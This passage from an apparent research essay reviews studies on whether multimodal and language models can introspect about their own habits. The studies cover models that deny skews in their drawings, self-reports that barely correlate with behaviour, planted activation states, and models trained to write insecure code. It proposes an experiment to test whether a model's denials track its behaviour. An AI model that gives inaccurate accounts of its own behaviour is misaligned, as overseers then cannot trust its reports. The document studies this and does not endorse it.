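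Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, using 350 invented facts and three other models. One fact was that a fictional player, Arvenbrock, has a number 10 jersey. The training prompts mentioned the jersey, but the number appeared only in the pictures.

| Model | Facts drawn correctly | Facts answered correctly in words |
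|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31% | 9% |
| GLM-Omni | 54% | 15% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61% | 20% |
| Random guessing | – | 16% |

SenseNova-U1 drew the right jersey number 88% of the time but never gave it in words. Li and colleagues then added training examples that combined drawing and answering for half of the facts. The models' accuracy when answering about the other half rose to between 17% and 29%. It was between 21% and 41% when the models drew a picture first and used it to answer. The gain from drawing first comes from reading the output, so it wouldn't count as self-report, though it could be a practical way to get more accurate answers.

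These experiments are about facts, and a fact about a jersey is different from a habit of drawing men. But they show that what a model learns through drawing may not be available when it answers in words, even if the learning took place in layers that both tasks use. A unified model could therefore deny a skew in its drawings without concealing anything. Learning also seems to transfer more easily from understanding pictures to drawing them than the reverse. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) summarises controlled studies in which training a model to understand pictures helped it to draw, while additional training in drawing did not consistently help it to understand. A model's self-report about its drawing would depend on the less reliable transfer, from drawing to understanding.

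### Can a language model describe its own habits?

Describing its own habits is an easier task for a text model, because the habit and the description are both text. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to answer questions about how they would respond to a prompt, such as "What would be the second character of your response?" The researchers also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, correctly predicted Llama's behaviour only 31.8% of the time. If Llama had only learned from the training examples, GPT-4o should have predicted its behaviour just as well.

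They then ran something close to the dependence test. They trained GPT-4o further on another model's answers, which changed its behaviour, but gave it no new descriptions of that behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. So its self-descriptions had partly followed the change, though they were still usually wrong.

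A skew is a pattern across many outputs, and Binder and colleagues also have some evidence on whether models can predict such patterns in their own outputs. Suppose a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, just as an image model might draw a man in 70% of its pictures of engineers. On a task like this, training Llama to predict itself cut the average error in its predicted shares from 23.0 to 8.7. Training a different model to predict Llama only reduced the error to 21.3.

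The method failed for longer outputs. Models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by working out the start of its answer internally, which is feasible for one word but probably not for a review. Generating a picture takes many steps too. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give in when a user challenged a correct answer or gave a hint. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. That failure is particularly relevant here because developers also try to stop models from giving in to users.

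Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model might predict itself better than another model does simply because the two models are different. To control for this, they compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. They measured which of two sentences each model gave the higher probability, then asked it which was grammatical. Its answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. This is good evidence against self-knowledge in models without special training, at least about grammar. The result is less of a problem for the GPT-4o experiment, in which the model's predictions changed when its behaviour did.

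Jan Betley and others (2025) trained models on examples of a habit, without describing it, and then asked the models about it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this in three settings. In one, a model learned to choose gambles over guaranteed rewards. When they asked it questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", they classified all of its responses as self-aware. In another, a model learned to write insecure code, and they classified about 85% of its responses as self-aware.

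This is the best precedent for an image system that could describe a habit nobody had described to it. But Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the models' original training text may already have linked insecure code with admissions of writing it. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that adding one fixed pattern to a model's activations had nearly the same effect as the training. A pattern that pushes a model towards risk might make it both choose gambles and write the word "risk". Lindsey describes a similar case, in which researchers stimulate neurons that make a model say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. The answer "I am thinking about love" would depend on the state, but the model might not have recognised anything about itself before producing the word. Lindsey therefore also requires that the model represent its state *as* its own, which is hard to demonstrate. Because a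 picture can't push towards a word as directly, an accurate description of a drawing habit would be harder to explain this way.

### Planting a state and asking about it

Researchers can also change a model's internal state directly and see whether its statements change to match. The simplest case is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had Google's Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. It was right in both of the examples they print. They count this as a minimal kind of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgement.

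*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to someone learning from a thermometer that they have a fever. The researchers repeated the task with four newer models and asked for either a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever it was. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text. So even this weak form of self-knowledge was mostly a guess from writing style.

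Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tried to rule out such guesses by planting a state that the text didn't reveal. To get a pattern for capital letters, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations for text in capitals and subtracted those for a control text. When Lindsey added this pattern while Claude was answering a question, Claude sometimes reported an unexpected thought about loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the pattern. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did this about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings.

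In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude gave something much like a denial. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked about it. Claude called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the pattern for "bread" in the activations before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its denial therefore depended partly on an earlier internal state and not only on how odd the word looked. If an image system's denials worked this way, they would pass the dependence test.

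Later studies suggest that this ability is limited. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A user couldn't learn from a report like that which stereotype was in a picture.

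*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an even wider gap. The researchers planted a state associated with pain, which changed the model's behaviour. They could still detect the state where the model was forming its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. Yet with one exception, an excess of 2.2 percentage points, none of their ways of asking drew more reports of the state than matched controls did. A drawing habit could similarly affect an image model's pictures without affecting what the model says.

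Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that ordinary training to describe their own states taught models to rely on signals that were merely correlated with those states. The researchers call this "causal bypass". Training the models on states the researchers had deliberately altered made their reports more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data. If a company used ordinary training to make an image system report that it favours men, the system might keep reporting this after the company had fixed the pictures.

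Other results are more positive. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they themselves would respond, although the ability doesn't carry over easily between tasks. All of these studies are about language models, and no published study seems to have tested whether a model can describe how it tends to draw.

### Denials that change with the wording

When Comșa and Shanahan simply asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually replied, falsely, that it didn't have one. When the prompt mentioned that Gemini was a language model and had a temperature setting, it sometimes gave an estimate.

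A model can also stop denying something when the prompt changes, even though the evidence against the denial stays the same. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which by default denied that anyone had done so. Its activations showed clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model detected 39.9% of the planted concepts, up from 0.3%. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the document hadn't just made the model more willing to say yes. Even when it denied the planting, the model had information about it that it could use under a different prompt. It is therefore risky to conclude from one denial that a model has no access to a habit.

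Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared how 25 models describe themselves with how they behave. The models answered 300 questions about habits such as excessive caution, 30 times each. People then rated samples of the models' actual responses. Each model described itself very consistently, but the correlation between the models' descriptions and people's ratings averaged only 0.09 across five traits. It was −0.14 for caution, even though people rated that trait most reliably. The highest correlation was 0.40, for talkativeness, and even that figure is uncertain with 25 models.

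Consistency also depended on the kind of question. Contreras asked about the same habits with general statements and with short scenarios. The two versions ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. The models' self-descriptions were thus stable when a question was repeated but not when its form changed, and they reveal little about how the models behave. By the criteria used for people, such self-descriptions are poor evidence of endorsement. Contreras suggests that post-training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making them behave as they describe.

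Assigned roles and system prompts could change a denial even more. An operator can tell a chatbot to act as a proud company spokesperson or as a cynical art critic, and we'd expect the spokesperson to defend the pictures and the critic to attack them. Comșa and Shanahan give a similar explanation for Gemini's account of how it had written a poem. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini couldn't have done, and they think it was playing the part of a human writer.

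If a chatbot's denial changes with the role it is given while its pictures stay equally skewed, the denial reports the role's view. Researchers testing this would have to count the pictures under each role, because a system prompt can also change what the chatbot asks the generator to draw. A denial that persisted in every role could still be a stock phrase that the developers had trained in thoroughly. A model's general rejection of a stereotype could show some marks of endorsement even if its description of its own pictures showed none.

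### People have no inner reporter either

The dependence test may be unfair, because people could fail it too. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right said they did so because of the quality of the fabric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Turpin and others (2023) saw a close parallel in language models. When every example in a prompt listed the correct answer first, the models started to favour the first option but gave other reasons for their choices.

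Comșa and Shanahan describe philosophical accounts on which people have no direct view of what causes their behaviour, and know their own minds much as they know other people's, by interpreting what they do. When people predict their own IAT scores, much of their accuracy probably comes from inference. Aerni and colleagues mention optic aphasia, a brain disorder in which people can recognise an object in front of them but can't name it from sight.

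This reply defeats a common argument that a model's denial must be empty if different processes produce its words and its pictures. People may also use different processes to react to a group and to describe their reaction. Unified models therefore probably differ from people in degree, and the size of the difference depends on how much the drawing affects the answers.

But people need evidence to infer their habits. Hahn's participants had their reactions to the pictures, and most people also have years of memories of their own behaviour, including times when others objected to it. If their reactions changed, those memories and their self-descriptions could gradually change too. A chatbot that begins each conversation without a record of its earlier pictures has no such evidence. There is also little to tie its words to one particular system. Comșa and Shanahan point out that any language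 model can take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier replies.

For a chatbot with a separate image generator, the difference seems to be one of kind. Its company could replace the generator overnight, and the chatbot would have no information that "its" habits had changed until it received some new pictures. Someone who describes a stranger's prejudices from general knowledge is in a similar position, and we wouldn't call their mistakes self-deception.

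If an image system could look up its last 1,000 pictures, it might estimate its skew more accurately than most people could estimate their own. It would still fail the strict test because it would be inferring the skew from its output. A person who learned about their bias only by watching their own behavior would fail too, so this failure doesn't make the system less like a person. But the system's statements would not be evidence of an inner conflict, since an outsider with the same log could make them just as well.

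### Retraining the pictures and asking again

An experiment could settle whether a particular unified model's written answers about its drawing depend on how it actually draws. Researchers would take two copies of an open model such as Janus-Pro and train one to draw engineers as women 90% of the time and the other to do so 10% of the time. The training data would include no prompts that mention sex and no written answers about engineers. Liu and colleagues have shown that this kind of retraining can work by using it to greatly narrow VILA-U's gap between men and women.

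The researchers would then open new conversations with no pictures in them and ask each copy how many of the next 100 engineers it drew would be women. They would use many wordings and several roles. A simple measure of dependence is

(difference between the copies' stated percentages) / (difference between the percentages they draw)

A score of 1 means the statements follow the drawing perfectly, and 0 means they don't follow it at all. Suppose one copy draws women in 90% of its images and another in 10%, but their stated figures are 34% and 30%. The statements differ by 4 points and the drawings by 80, so the score is 4/80, or 0.05, and the statements hardly depend on the drawing.

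A high score could still be misleading. Both tasks use some of the same layers, so the new pictures might change what the model associates with engineers in general. The researchers should also ask each copy how many real engineers are women, and how many women a different image model would draw. If those answers changed just as much, the high score would reflect a change in the model's general associations with engineers rather than knowledge of its own behavior. The researchers could also teach the copies a habit that no training text describes, such as placing engineers on the left of the picture, so that general knowledge about biased image models couldn't supply the answer.

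The reverse experiment would show whether the model's words affect its pictures. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) has a suitable design, in which researchers teach a model facts about invented characters through text and then ask it to draw the characters.

The results on faces and jerseys suggest that current unified models would score close to zero in the main experiment. The results on gambling and insecure code are more encouraging, because those models described habits they had learned only from examples. Even if Janus-Pro scored low, a larger model, or one whose training links drawing and answering more closely, might score higher. If a model did score well, any false denial it gave would need a different explanation, because it would have had the information to answer correctly.
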